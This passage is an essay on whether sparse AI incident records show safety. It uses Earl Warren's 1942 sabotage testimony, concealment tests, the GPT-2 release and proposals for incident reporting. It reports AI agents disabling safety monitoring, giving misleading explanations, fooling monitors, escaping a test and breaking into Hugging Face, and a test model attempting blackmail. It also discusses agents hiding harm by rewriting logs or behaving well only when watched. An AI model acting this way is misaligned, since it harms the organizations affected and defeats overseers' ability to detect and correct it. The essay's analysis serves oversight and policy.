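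The comparative sense is more useful for the dispute over missing incident reports. Suppose one person believes that AI agents cause thousands of serious incidents a year, few of which are publicly reported, and a sceptic believes that they cause only a few. Both would expect a short public list, so the list can't settle their disagreement. The sceptic can't fairly call the other view unfalsifiable just because it fits a short list, since the sceptic's own view does too. But the two would expect to find different things in companies' logs, so a search of the logs could test both views.

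Two explanations can fit the evidence equally well without being equally probable. Someone who brings you a plate of cookies could be generous or could be gaining your trust in order to poison you later, but generosity is much more likely. Anyone who claims there are thousands of hidden incidents still needs a reason to expect them, such as the rate at which agents cause incidents in tests that resemble ordinary use.

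### Earl Warren's ominous sign

Earl Warren's testimony to a congressional committee in 1942 is a notorious example of the mistake that sceptics have in mind. Warren, then attorney general of California and later chief justice of the United States, testified in San Francisco on 21 February, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. He warned of a fifth column, meaning secret supporters of the enemy, among the state's residents of Japanese descent.

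In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, Warren acknowledged that there had been no sabotage in California since the war began, and complained that many people took this to mean that the enemy had planned none. He called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Perhaps more than anything else, it convinced him that the enemy had timed its sabotage for a later date, as it had timed Pearl Harbor. When the committee's chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves early, Warren agreed, saying that a few scattered attacks would have put everybody on the alert.

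Yudkowsky, whom Barnett and colleagues accuse of unfalsifiable theorizing, criticized Warren in his 2007 essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* for treating the lack of sabotage as evidence of a fifth column. He conceded that a fifth column might delay its sabotage, but argued that sabotage is even less likely if no fifth column exists. The lack of sabotage was therefore evidence against a fifth column, however weak.

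Yudkowsky took the story from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who calls Warren the governor and says a questioner pointed out the lack of sabotage. The transcript shows that Warren was not yet governor and that he raised the subject himself. He had also warned of fifth-column activity in the spring of 1941, according to a biographical account published by Bunk, a history website. So he already held his suspicion when he considered the lack of sabotage, and he interpreted it to fit.

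Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay defended Warren's logic, though not his conclusion. They pointed out that he had three possibilities in mind: no plot, an open plot whose members commit sabotage whenever they can, and a waiting plot whose members hold back for one large attack. The absence of sabotage is evidence against an open plot, which makes a waiting plot more probable.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the strength of this defence. Suppose that an observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to there being no plot, 0.1 to an open plot and 0.1 to a waiting plot. Eleven weeks without sabotage are certain if there is no plot or a waiting plot, but have a probability of only 0.2 if there is an open plot. To find the new probabilities, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of eleven weeks without sabotage in that case, then divides each product by the sum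 of all three, which is 0.8 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.92.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plot | 0.80 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Open plot | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Waiting plot | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Any plot (open or waiting) | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.13 |

The probability of a waiting plot rises from 0.10 to 0.11, but the probability that there is any plot falls from 0.20 to 0.13, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. The absence of a plot is still eight times as probable as a waiting plot, because silence was certain in both cases and so raises both probabilities by the same factor.

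Warren seems to have started from very different beliefs, since he testified that the enemy had "unquestionably" planned sabotage in California. Suppose he gave no plot a probability of only 0.05 and divided the rest equally between the other two possibilities. After eleven weeks of silence, the probability of a waiting plot rises from 0.475 to 0.77, while the probability of any plot falls only from 0.95 to 0.92. Someone with these beliefs could reasonably say that silence had convinced him that the sabotage was timed, but not that silence was evidence that there would be sabotage.

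Silence could also be ominous, even though it makes a plot less likely, if a waiting plot would do far more damage than an open one. The expected damage is the sum of each plot's damage multiplied by its probability. With the numbers in the table, silence raises the expected damage if a waiting plot would be more than nine times as destructive as an open one. This is probably the best defence of Warren's remark, but it depends on how likely he thought a waiting plot was before the silence, and the silence was no evidence for that estimate.

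Warren had poor reasons to be so sure at first. Hiltzik (2021) reports in *The talk of raising a statue to Earl Warren* that the FBI and the military had found no evidence of sabotage or spying by Japanese residents. Warren relied partly on maps showing that Japanese families farmed land near airfields, power lines and factories. Hiltzik explains that California law barred Japanese immigrants from owning land or leasing it for more than three years, which pushed many of them onto plots nobody else wanted.

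Other parts of the testimony are worse than the remark about sabotage. Warren had asked some 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty. None had, and he treated this as suspicious too, although people who know of no disloyalty have none to report. He also told the committee that there was no way to establish whether a person of Japanese descent was loyal, though he thought officials could judge Germans and Italians fairly well. By that standard, nothing Japanese residents did could count in their favour. The government later removed and incarcerated more than 110,000 people. In his posthumous memoirs, Warren wrote that he regretted his testimony.

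Warren also made a kind of monitoring argument. He complained that local police had orders to pass any report of subversion to the FBI without investigating it, which he compared to fighting blindfolded. This may have been a good reason to doubt that the police would have uncovered a plot. But the FBI was free to investigate, so the sensible response was to ask what it had found.

### What silence about AI can and cannot show

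The likelihood ratio for a lack of records is never above 1, so a lack of records can't be evidence that AI is causing harm, however poor the monitoring is. Poor monitoring can only remove the reassurance that a lack of records would otherwise give. A supporter who argued that AI must be dangerous because so few incidents are on record would be making the mistake that Yudkowsky found in Warren's testimony.

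The calculation about expected damage is less of a worry for harm that has already happened. It depends on the worst possibility being the hardest to see, as when plotters are waiting to act, but the worst past AI harms are usually the easiest to see. The calculation could matter more for an AI system that behaves well until it has the power to do great damage.

Suppose an AI company publishes the results of a safety audit every month for two years, then skips a month without explanation. Readers should become somewhat more worried, because a company is more likely to hold back a bad result than a good one. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's proof, because readers are reacting to the absence of a reassuring report, not to a lack of reported harm.

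### Unwatched harm and concealed harm

People who think that AI does more harm than the record shows may mean that the harm is *unwatched* or that it is *concealed*. Unwatched harm leaves traces, such as log entries, that nobody has examined. Harm is concealed when an AI system falsifies the traces, misleads the people who ask about them, or behaves well only while it expects somebody to be watching.

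Investigators can test a claim of unwatched harm by improving the monitoring. Suppose someone claims that AI agents at a large company cause 100 incidents a year and that reviewers catch 5% of them. If the claim is true and the company improves its monitoring until reviewers catch 90%, the number on record should rise from about 5 to about 90. If the number stays near zero, the claim is false.

The same improvement could leave concealed harm undetected. If the agents can rewrite every log that the reviewers read, 100 incidents will produce a count of zero both before and after, just as if there had been none. In order to separate concealment from safety, investigators need tests that target the concealment itself:

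| Test | If harm is unwatched | If AI conceals harm | If there is little harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search old logs thoroughly | Many unrecorded incidents | Few incidents, or none | Few incidents, or none |
| Compare an agent's account of its work with records it can't alter | The two mostly agree | The account leaves out or disguises harmful actions | The two mostly agree |
| Test an agent when it appears that nobody is watching | It behaves much as usual | It behaves worse than when watched | It behaves well either way |
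| Study earlier, weaker models | Carelessness and mistakes | Some clumsy attempts at concealment | Few problems |

Each of these tests has limits. A capable agent may realize it is being tested even when nobody appears to be watching. Weaker models could also have been honest because they weren't able to deceive, even though a stronger one is not honest. But the predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong, at least for an AI system that sometimes fails to hide what it does.

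There is some evidence of such failures. Two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened the company's safety monitoring, employees have described unreleased models that gave misleading explanations, and some AI monitors believed an Anthropic agent's false claim that it was in a simulation. The Anthropic agent may have been mistaken rather than deceptive, but the monitors failed either way. There is therefore more specific evidence of concealment by AI than there was of the poisoned cookies or Warren's fifth column.

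All these cases were discovered, so they are examples of failed concealment. A bank that catches a few clumsy forgeries has reason to suspect that it has accepted better ones, but it can't tell from the ones it caught how many it missed. To estimate that number, it would have to re-examine a sample of accepted notes with a more reliable method. Likewise, the known cases make it plausible that AI systems have successfully hidden some harmful actions, but they don't show that this is common.

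The charge made by Barnett and colleagues is correct, however, when the hypothesis is perfect concealment. If an AI system leaves no trace in any log, never reveals itself in a test and never contradicts an outside record, no observation made so far could distinguish it from a safe one. The hypothesis could still be true, and somebody might have theoretical reasons for believing it, but neither sparse records nor a search that finds nothing is evidence for it.

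The distinction matters most when a supporter changes from one explanation to the other. Suppose she says that few incidents are on record because nobody has looked. A company then searches its logs thoroughly and finds nothing, and she replies that its agents must have hidden the evidence. If she has no way to check this, she has made her claim unfalsifiable. But if she points out that the company relied on AI reviewers, and that such reviewers have accepted an agent's false account before, the company could test her objection by planting disguised incidents in the logs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

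If the reviewers caught nearly all the planted incidents and still found no real ones, she would have to give up the claim that the logs contain many incidents of that kind. She could still believe that AI systems hide incidents too well for any reviewer to detect. But she would then need to argue that they are able and inclined to do so, because she could no longer blame the lack of evidence on a failure to look.

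## Whether either side moves the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as sufficient evidence after the evidence has come in. It lets a person make a testable claim and still avoid admitting a mistake. Sceptics accuse people who warn about AI of doing this whenever a predicted harm fails to appear, and those people accuse sceptics of it whenever a real incident occurs.

### How to recognize it

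Suppose a tenant complains that her boiler is broken. The landlord says it works, but promises to replace it if she sends a photograph of a thermometer showing less than 15°C indoors. She sends one, and he asks for a plumber's report. She sends that, and he asks for one from a second plumber. His claim was falsifiable, and her photograph falsified it by his original standard. It would have been unfalsifiable if he had said that the boiler was heating the flat in a way no thermometer or plumber could detect.

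Some new demands are fair. If the photograph shows the thermometer beside an open window, the landlord can reasonably ask for something better, as long as he explains what was wrong with the old test and would be just as strict about a warm reading taken beside a radiator. Or his brother may have promised to accept a photograph while the landlord always wanted a plumber's report, in which case the two have different standards and neither has changed his.

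To show that someone has moved the goalposts, a critic needs two statements by the same person or organization. The earlier one must set a standard definite enough for evidence to meet, and the evidence must have met it. The later one must set a higher standard, for a reason the person or organization would not apply to evidence on the other side. Many accusations in the AI dispute fail because they compare remarks by different people or because nobody set a definite standard.

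### GPT-2 in OpenAI's own words

Critics of people who warn about AI say that the harms these people predicted from earlier models never appeared, and that they explained away each miss and shifted their fears to the next model. GPT-2 is the usual example. In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* recalled that OpenAI had refused to release the full model, "claiming it was too dangerous", and described this as the start of a marketing tactic of emphasizing apocalyptic danger.

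OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, was much milder and did not mention a catastrophe. The company wrote that it could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It withheld the full model and released a much smaller one, but called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

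OpenAI's announcement also did not say when misuse would happen or how much there would be, so it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong. OpenAI did ask governments to monitor the effects of AI more systematically, and that monitoring would have helped to show whether the announcement was right.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to its 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the delay was meant to give researchers time to reduce the risk of misuse and the public time to become a little more suspicious of what they read.

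OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. But people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next smaller version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

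When OpenAI found no misuse of GPT-2, it reported the result and released the full model rather than redefining misuse, which is honest revision. It added that it could not be aware of all threats, and it had some reason to say so. Its detection software recognized about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too inaccurate to rely on without other checks. Somebody could have filled a forum with GPT-2's writing without anyone being able to prove it. The lack of known misuse was therefore fairly weak evidence that there had been none.

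Defenders of OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the full GPT-2 model can say that caution prevented harm. Programmers gave the same explanation after computers kept working on 1 January 2000, and it was a good one because they had spent years repairing the software and had said beforehand that repaired software would work. It is a poor explanation for GPT-2 because the delay lasted only nine months, and other organizations had released larger models before it ended.

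They can also say that GPT-2 was not good enough to do much harm, but that better models would be. OpenAI did not invent this explanation after the fact. It wrote in May 2019 that the risk of misuse was higher for larger versions of the model, and added in November that misuse would become more likely if the text became more reliable and coherent.

Later models have partly borne out OpenAI's 2019 warning. The California report, for example, lists scams among the AI risks with clear evidence of harm. OpenAI was writing about both GPT-2 itself and "systems like GPT-2". The warning looks like a false alarm about that one model, but it named the right kinds of misuse for the technology as a whole, though not how much there would be. A supporter who cites it as a success and a sceptic who cites it as a failure may both be right, because they are judging different claims.

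### Warnings that are not due yet

Critics sometimes count a warning as a failure before its date has passed. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong until 2043.

People can call for regulation without predicting disaster, just as a town can require smoke alarms in every house without expecting every house to burn down. Some proposals from 2023 would have placed heavy duties on models that now look weak and harmless. Those proposals may have been bad policy, but they are failed forecasts only if their supporters also said that such models would cause a catastrophe.

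Several warnings from September 2026 include a timeframe. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen also reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

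The word "could" makes these warnings hard to score. If nobody has taken over the internet by September 2027, Amodei can say that AI was able to do it and that precautions or luck prevented it. To check his claim, researchers would have to test whether AI systems at the time had the necessary abilities.

A probability such as Hubinger's is also hard to refute. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen. If forecasters gave 28 independent warnings of this kind and none came true, that still wouldn't quite meet the 5% threshold scientists often use to reject a hypothesis, because correct estimates would produce the same result about 5.2% of the time (0.9^28). Extinction can happen only once, so nobody will ever have such a record. People who give these warnings can be judged sooner only if they also predict events that should lead up to the disaster.

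At least one writer who worries about catastrophe has set a deadline, proposing that if AI capable of disempowering humanity does not appear within ten years, it will be fair to say that the AI safety movement cried wolf.

### Reading incident counts both ways

Low incident counts do little to reassure supporters of the monitoring argument, yet some people who warn about AI cite rising counts as a sign of growing danger. A sceptic may reasonably ask whether any count would reassure them.

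The two readings are compatible if monitoring is poor but steady. A bathroom scale that always reads ten kilos too low gives the wrong weight, but it still shows whether you have gained any. If the detection probability d is 0.05 in both years and the count rises from 10 to 20, the true number has risen from about 200 to about 400. The count is therefore a reasonable guide to the trend, apart from chance variation, even though it is far below the total.

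A supporter is being inconsistent if she assumes that the detection rate d is steady when the count rises but blames worse monitoring when the count falls. Asking her beforehand what a fall would mean is a good way to check. If monitoring stays at least as good and AI is used as widely as before, a fall should make her think that AI is causing fewer incidents.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Some say that low counts show AI is safe but rising counts only show growing publicity. Suppose the true number of incidents was the same in 2024 and 2025, and better recording explains the whole rise in the AI Incident Database's total from 233 to 362. Then the share of incidents recorded was 362/233, or about 1.55, times as high in 2025 as in 2024. Since that share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 64% in 2024, so the database missed at least 36% of that year's incidents. A sceptic who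 uses publicity to explain the rise therefore can't also assume that the 2024 count was nearly complete.

The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares the incidents of summer 2026 to cockroaches, because a person who sees one in the kitchen can usually assume there are more behind the wall. That inference is sound if nobody has looked behind the wall, but weaker after a thorough search. Anthropic's wider search of its logs found no new break-ins as severe as those already known, so the known ones are not a sign of hundreds more in its logs. The comparison works better for companies that have not published a search.

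The Nation also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR. She doubts there will be another warning as clear, because later groups of agents could cover their tracks better and companies could play down what they find. Cotra said this before any quiet period began, so she would not be moving the goalposts if she repeated it during one. But if the next two years are quiet, her prediction can't be evidence that agents are hiding something, and she would still need tests aimed at concealment to show that they are.

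One incident can support both sides. *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (Pueyo, 2026) asks whether people should be more frightened because an AI escaped its test environment or feel safer because everyone survived. The escape is evidence that developers will sometimes fail to contain their agents. Everyone's survival is only weak evidence that such failures won't lead to disaster, because the worst fears are about systems more capable than those OpenAI was testing in July.

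### Whether sceptics changed their standard

The charge against sceptics is that they asked for real cases, dismissed laboratory results as contrived, and then dismissed the real cases of 2026 as harmless or as the result of faulty tests. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* comes close to making this charge. It cites worrying behaviour in earlier controlled tests, describes the attack on Hugging Face as a real case, and then responds to people on Bluesky who dismissed the attack. One called it a marketing pitch, another objected that software has no intentions, and a third said the model had merely learned from stories about hackers.

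The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, makes good points against all three. OpenAI would be taking a large risk if it advertised its products by losing control of them, and a company whose data has been stolen will not much care whether the thief is sentient. But these were three different people, and the column quotes nothing they said before July. They may have been wrong about the attack without ever promising to take a real case seriously.

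Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* has a similar weakness, because it doesn't name the sceptics it describes. It says they used to claim that AI would be dangerous only if companies could "magically" obtain billions of dollars of computing power and make their systems a thousand times larger. Companies later did both. A sceptic who made this claim and has since found a new objection owes readers an explanation.

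Some sceptics set a standard for evidence of harm before the summer of 2026, and it usually required something worse than a break-in. NetChoice objected in 2024 that nobody had misused a foundation model to cause a mass casualty event. The attack on Hugging Face was not one, so NetChoice could dismiss it without changing its standard, though that standard may be too high.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an online essay that its author clarified in January 2026, sets a standard that the evidence could meet more easily, which is that results should withstand scrutiny and replication. It also warns against using evidence for one claim to support another, such as treating progress in coding as proof of progress in everything else.

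The claim that AI agents sometimes attack real systems without instructions now comes fairly close to this standard. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, METR investigated OpenAI's agents, and the UK's AI Security Institute saw related behaviour in its own tests. The claim that AI will cause human extinction is still far from meeting it. The essay's author can accept the first claim and reject the second without changing the standard. A commenter on the essay asked what neutral criteria sceptics use for "evidence", which is the right question to ask before the next incident.

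It can also be fair to call a laboratory result contrived. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer was to have "something to describe to policymakers" that would make the risk feel real. Researchers who design a scenario to be striking can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would happen in an ordinary office. A sceptic who makes this objection is asking for evidence from real use, and should give real cases more weight when they arrive.

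### What named critics said about the 2026 incidents

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, made relevant statements before and after the attack on Hugging Face. In June 2025 he complained of hype that had "massively overstated" what AI could do then and in the near future, according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*. But he had earlier appeared alongside Altman in support of strong regulation.

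Soon after OpenAI announced the attack, Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, called it "a training exercise, not a real-life incident". Taken alone, this looks like the behaviour the critics describe, and it is a poor description of what happened to Hugging Face, which was not part of any exercise. But Marcus also wrote that the pressure on cybersecurity was serious, that more such incidents would follow, and that the attack should be a wake-up call, and he proposed slowing down or pausing. He still doubted the companies' claims and wanted them regulated, as he always had.

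Other critics rejected the story of a rogue AI without saying that the attack was harmless:

| Critic | View of the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Distributed AI Research Institute | OpenAI's announcement was "branding and marketing" that underplayed how serious the attack was |
| John Thickstun, Cornell University | Mainly a public-relations story meant to make OpenAI's technology look powerful, though models are getting good at finding security flaws |
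| Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now Institute | OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the attack |
| Alan Woodward, University of Surrey | The agent did what OpenAI asked, by cheating |
| Virginia Dignum, Umeå University | Evidence about OpenAI's safeguards and testing, not about a will of the software's own |

Gebru's view appears in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) and Thickstun's in the Hindustan Times article. Both mentioned marketing, but Gebru thought OpenAI had made the attack sound less serious than it was, while Thickstun thought OpenAI was using it to look impressive. Treating their remarks as the opinion of a single "sceptic" would make that opinion contradictory.

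*What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* (AI Now Institute) includes comments by Khlaaf, and *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Woodward. Dignum is the clearest on policy. In *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'* (The Indian Express), she argues that if the developer is at fault, governments should require pre-release testing and incident reports, and hold companies liable for foreseeable harm.

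Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), on a conservative US opinion site, starts from much the same diagnosis and objects to expanding government authority. So deciding who was to blame does not settle the argument over regulation, nor does it change the number of incidents. An agent that breaks into a company has caused an incident whether the fault lies in its training or with the engineers who left it running.

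Clear changes of mind are hard to find. In September, Franzen was still unworried about extinction and more afraid of people using AI to oppress or kill others. A former software developer came closer to changing their mind in *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), a December guest column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The column is a good example of honest revision. The developer had always assumed that a program under test would stay inside its test environment and wrote that the attack had violated this assumption, but remained unconvinced by most doom scenarios.

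In September, *AI 185 Preference Cascade* described people who were "finally" admitting they thought AI might kill everyone. If they had thought so all along, they had become more willing to say so but had not changed their minds.

### Stating predictions in advance

A demand for "more evidence" can continue indefinitely if nobody says how much is enough. Astral Codex Ten describes the same problem in the case for delaying a pause in AI development until AI can help more with safety research. AI will always be more helpful in another year, so there will always be a reason to wait.

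Each side can avoid moving the goalposts by writing down in advance what it expects, by what date and under what monitoring. The two sides need to agree on the monitoring because otherwise those who predicted harm can blame poor detection if little is found, and sceptics can say that the auditors counted trivial events if a lot is found.

In an invented example, a supporter of the monitoring argument and a sceptic agree before 2027 to count break-ins in which an AI agent enters another organization's computers without permission and reads, copies or changes private data. They exclude failed attempts but include break-ins during tests, even if an engineer's mistake made them possible. Independent auditors search the agents' logs for 2027 at five named frontier developers, and by 30 June 2028 they publish the number of break-ins that nobody had made public within 90 days.

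| Unreported break-ins found | Supporter's forecast | Sceptic's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 10% | 70% |
| 6 to 19 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 or more | 70% | 10% |

The supporter also promises that if the auditors find five or fewer, she will stop saying that break-ins by these companies' agents often go unreported. The sceptic promises that if they find 20 or more, he will stop citing the short public list as evidence that such break-ins are rare.

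To check the auditors, an outside team hides 50 invented break-ins in copies of the logs. If the auditors find fewer than 40 of them, or if a company refuses access, the parties cancel the test and neither side claims a win.

An observer who initially trusted both forecasters equally could use the result to choose between them. If the auditors find 25 unreported break-ins, the observer should be about 88% confident in the supporter's forecast over the sceptic's, because the supporter gave the range containing 25 seven times the probability that the sceptic did. If they find three, the same calculation favours the sceptic. If they find ten, the observer learns nothing about which forecaster to trust, because both gave that range a probability of 20%.

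Developers might become more careful once they know auditors are coming. The supporter could then lose because the audit had made AI safer. The parties could allow for this by agreeing on a separate forecast for 2026 and asking the auditors to search surviving logs from that year as well, since new precautions can't change what agents have already done.

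## What follows for regulation and monitoring

If most AI incidents go unrecorded, a short list of them should give legislators little reassurance, but a short list is no reason to ban anything either. The monitoring argument, if its premises hold, supports rules that would show how many incidents there are. Whether the benefits of such rules outweigh their drawbacks is a separate question.

### Rules on how developers work

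Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. For companion chatbots, a law against offering them to children would be substantive, while a requirement to check each year whether heavy users are losing touch with their friends, and to publish the results, would be process regulation.

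Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because people learn most from required documentation of a risk when they know little about it. Mistakes are also easier to correct under process rules. If legislators ban a harmless chatbot, its users lose it and nobody may ever discover the error. If they instead require its developer to survey users, a good survey will show that the chatbot is harmless.

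California's SB 1047 combined process regulation, in the form of safety protocols and outside audits, with a substantive ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Lofgren's objection that nobody could reliably test for the harms in the bill is a strong argument against the ban but a weaker one against a duty to report what the tests found. Compulsory assessments that rely on poor tests could still produce long documents containing little information.

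Newsom had objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. Casper and colleagues agree that these can be poor proxies for risk, but argue that misclassifying a model matters less under a process rule. If a threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, a registration requirement gives the developer some extra paperwork, whereas a ban would prevent the model's release.

The distinction is sometimes blurred. If a law requires an outside assessment before release and no assessor is free for six months, the developer has to wait that long to release its model.

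### Fifteen ways to get evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for process regulation, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Documentation | Registration of frontier models, even if only the developer uses them; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring reports after release; security measures; computing power; shutdown procedures |
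| Accountability | Redacted documents for the public and full ones for the authorities; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Risk-mitigation practices | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Only some of these measures would do much to raise the detection probability d. Incident reports and monitoring after release would raise it directly. The government could use a record of a developer's computing power to see who might be training a very capable model, but not to find out that a coding agent had deleted a customer database. Labels could help attribute harms to AI. If the synthetic voice that deceived the pensioner had carried a hidden mark, her bank could have recorded the fraud as an AI harm, but the caller could have used software that adds no mark.

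Letting courts compare companies' safety documents is the least familiar goal, and none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed in February 2025 had adopted it. It is meant to counter legal advice not to write dangers down. A company that keeps few safety records gives an opposing lawyer little to quote. If the court could compare those records with a competitor's thorough ones, the lack of documentation would itself look like negligence.

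At that time, they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals and the United States only one, a government institute. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

### Burden and the slide to heavier rules

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that 15 duties would burden developers by arguing that documentation requirements are generally far less burdensome than product restrictions. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding duties, such as risk assessments and staged releases.

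That reply is convincing for those three companies but less so for others. xAI and Midjourney had published far less by 2025, so the same duties might require more new work from them but would also produce more new information.

Light duties can also add up. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate one another. A company could reasonably object to describing the same deleted database on several forms. Wei and Heim did not fully analyze the costs and benefits of AI incident reporting, and they acknowledge that other measures might achieve its goals better.

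Another objection is that reporting duties would lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this could happen only if the reported information persuaded policymakers to adopt such rules, and that a democratic society should not be shielded from information about the products it uses.

Policymakers could misread the results of better monitoring. If a new law raises the detection rate d from 0.05 to 0.5, the number of recorded incidents will rise about tenfold even if AI has become no more dangerous. A government that improves detection should therefore publish an estimate of d alongside the incident count.

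Better information could also lead to lighter rules. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that reports may show some harms are less common than people expected.

### Common ground with the 2024 statement

Casper and colleagues treat the 2024 statement by Bommasani and 16 co-authors as a leading example of the demand for more evidence. They call its four milestones "unworkably vague". The first, for example, is a taxonomy of risks, though a large one already existed. They also complain that the statement called for incident reporting and monitoring without giving regulators a particular role in them.

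By July 2025, Bommasani and his co-authors had filled much of that gap with recommendations that largely overlap with Casper and colleagues' list. For example, they wanted governments to expand monitoring of harm after AI systems are released, and to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices to the public as well as officials.

Bommasani and his co-authors want lawmakers not to rely entirely on cost or computing power to decide who has duties, but Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules. The two groups may also disagree about how much evidence a ban would need. However, opponents of regulation can't fairly cite the 2024 statement against a duty to report incidents, because the statement called for incident reporting.

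Casado's position is also compatible with such a duty. He wants to know AI's marginal risk before lawmakers depart from the existing rules, and measuring that risk requires somebody to collect data on AI incidents. He could still object to the cost, or prefer that companies report voluntarily.

### What would make silence informative

If the probability d that an incident is recorded rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the 3/d limit on the expected number of incidents compatible with an empty record falls from 60 to 6. A reporting law can achieve this only if it improves the weakest step between an incident and the record.

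Suppose a developer logs 80% of what its agents do, its reviewers recognize 90% of the incidents in those logs, and it reports 70% of the incidents they recognize. Then d, the share of incidents that get reported, is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5. If the developer logs only 10% of its agents' activity, d can't exceed 0.1, even if its reviewers recognize every incident in the logs and it reports them all. GovAI therefore recommends that governments specify which data frontier developers must preserve.

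GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible. Hugging Face could not do this from its own records. If agents had to identify themselves to the websites they visit, a victim could tell from its records whom to contact, unless the agent had evaded the requirement.

Near misses matter because there may be many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI. If they are, a regulator that collects reports of near misses could learn about a weakness long before it hurts anyone.

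Reports of near misses also help regulators judge whether an absence of reported harm is due to a lack of monitoring. If a developer's agents carry out millions of tasks in a year and the developer reports neither a harmful incident nor a blocked attempt, the regulator should ask whether anyone is reading the logs.

Most of the serious incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 arose in testing, so a law that covered only released products would have missed them. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover training, evaluation and internal use, and wants independent investigators to examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board is such an investigator for US transport. It has no regulatory authority, and Wei and Heim say companies are more willing to take part in its investigations because they gain access to information about the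 accident.

### Candour and accountability

A reporting system also needs people willing to report. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could help prevent the next incident but also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court.

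Aviation has the best-known solution. Since 1975, pilots and others have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The US space agency NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone. People who file reports trust NASA partly because it does not regulate airlines.

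US railways copied this system, again run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing. AI companies compete intensely and guard technical details. Unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but AI company employees have almost no unions.

One study found that when US states made companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. But where the law exempted encrypted data, companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Companies may similarly use the death-or-injury condition in California's AI law to avoid reporting incidents.

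Punishing companies for what they report will discourage frank reports, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need one reporting system for learning from incidents and another for holding companies accountable. For AI, this could mean a compulsory channel for reporting serious harm and a protected one for engineers who have seen a near miss.

### The designs on offer

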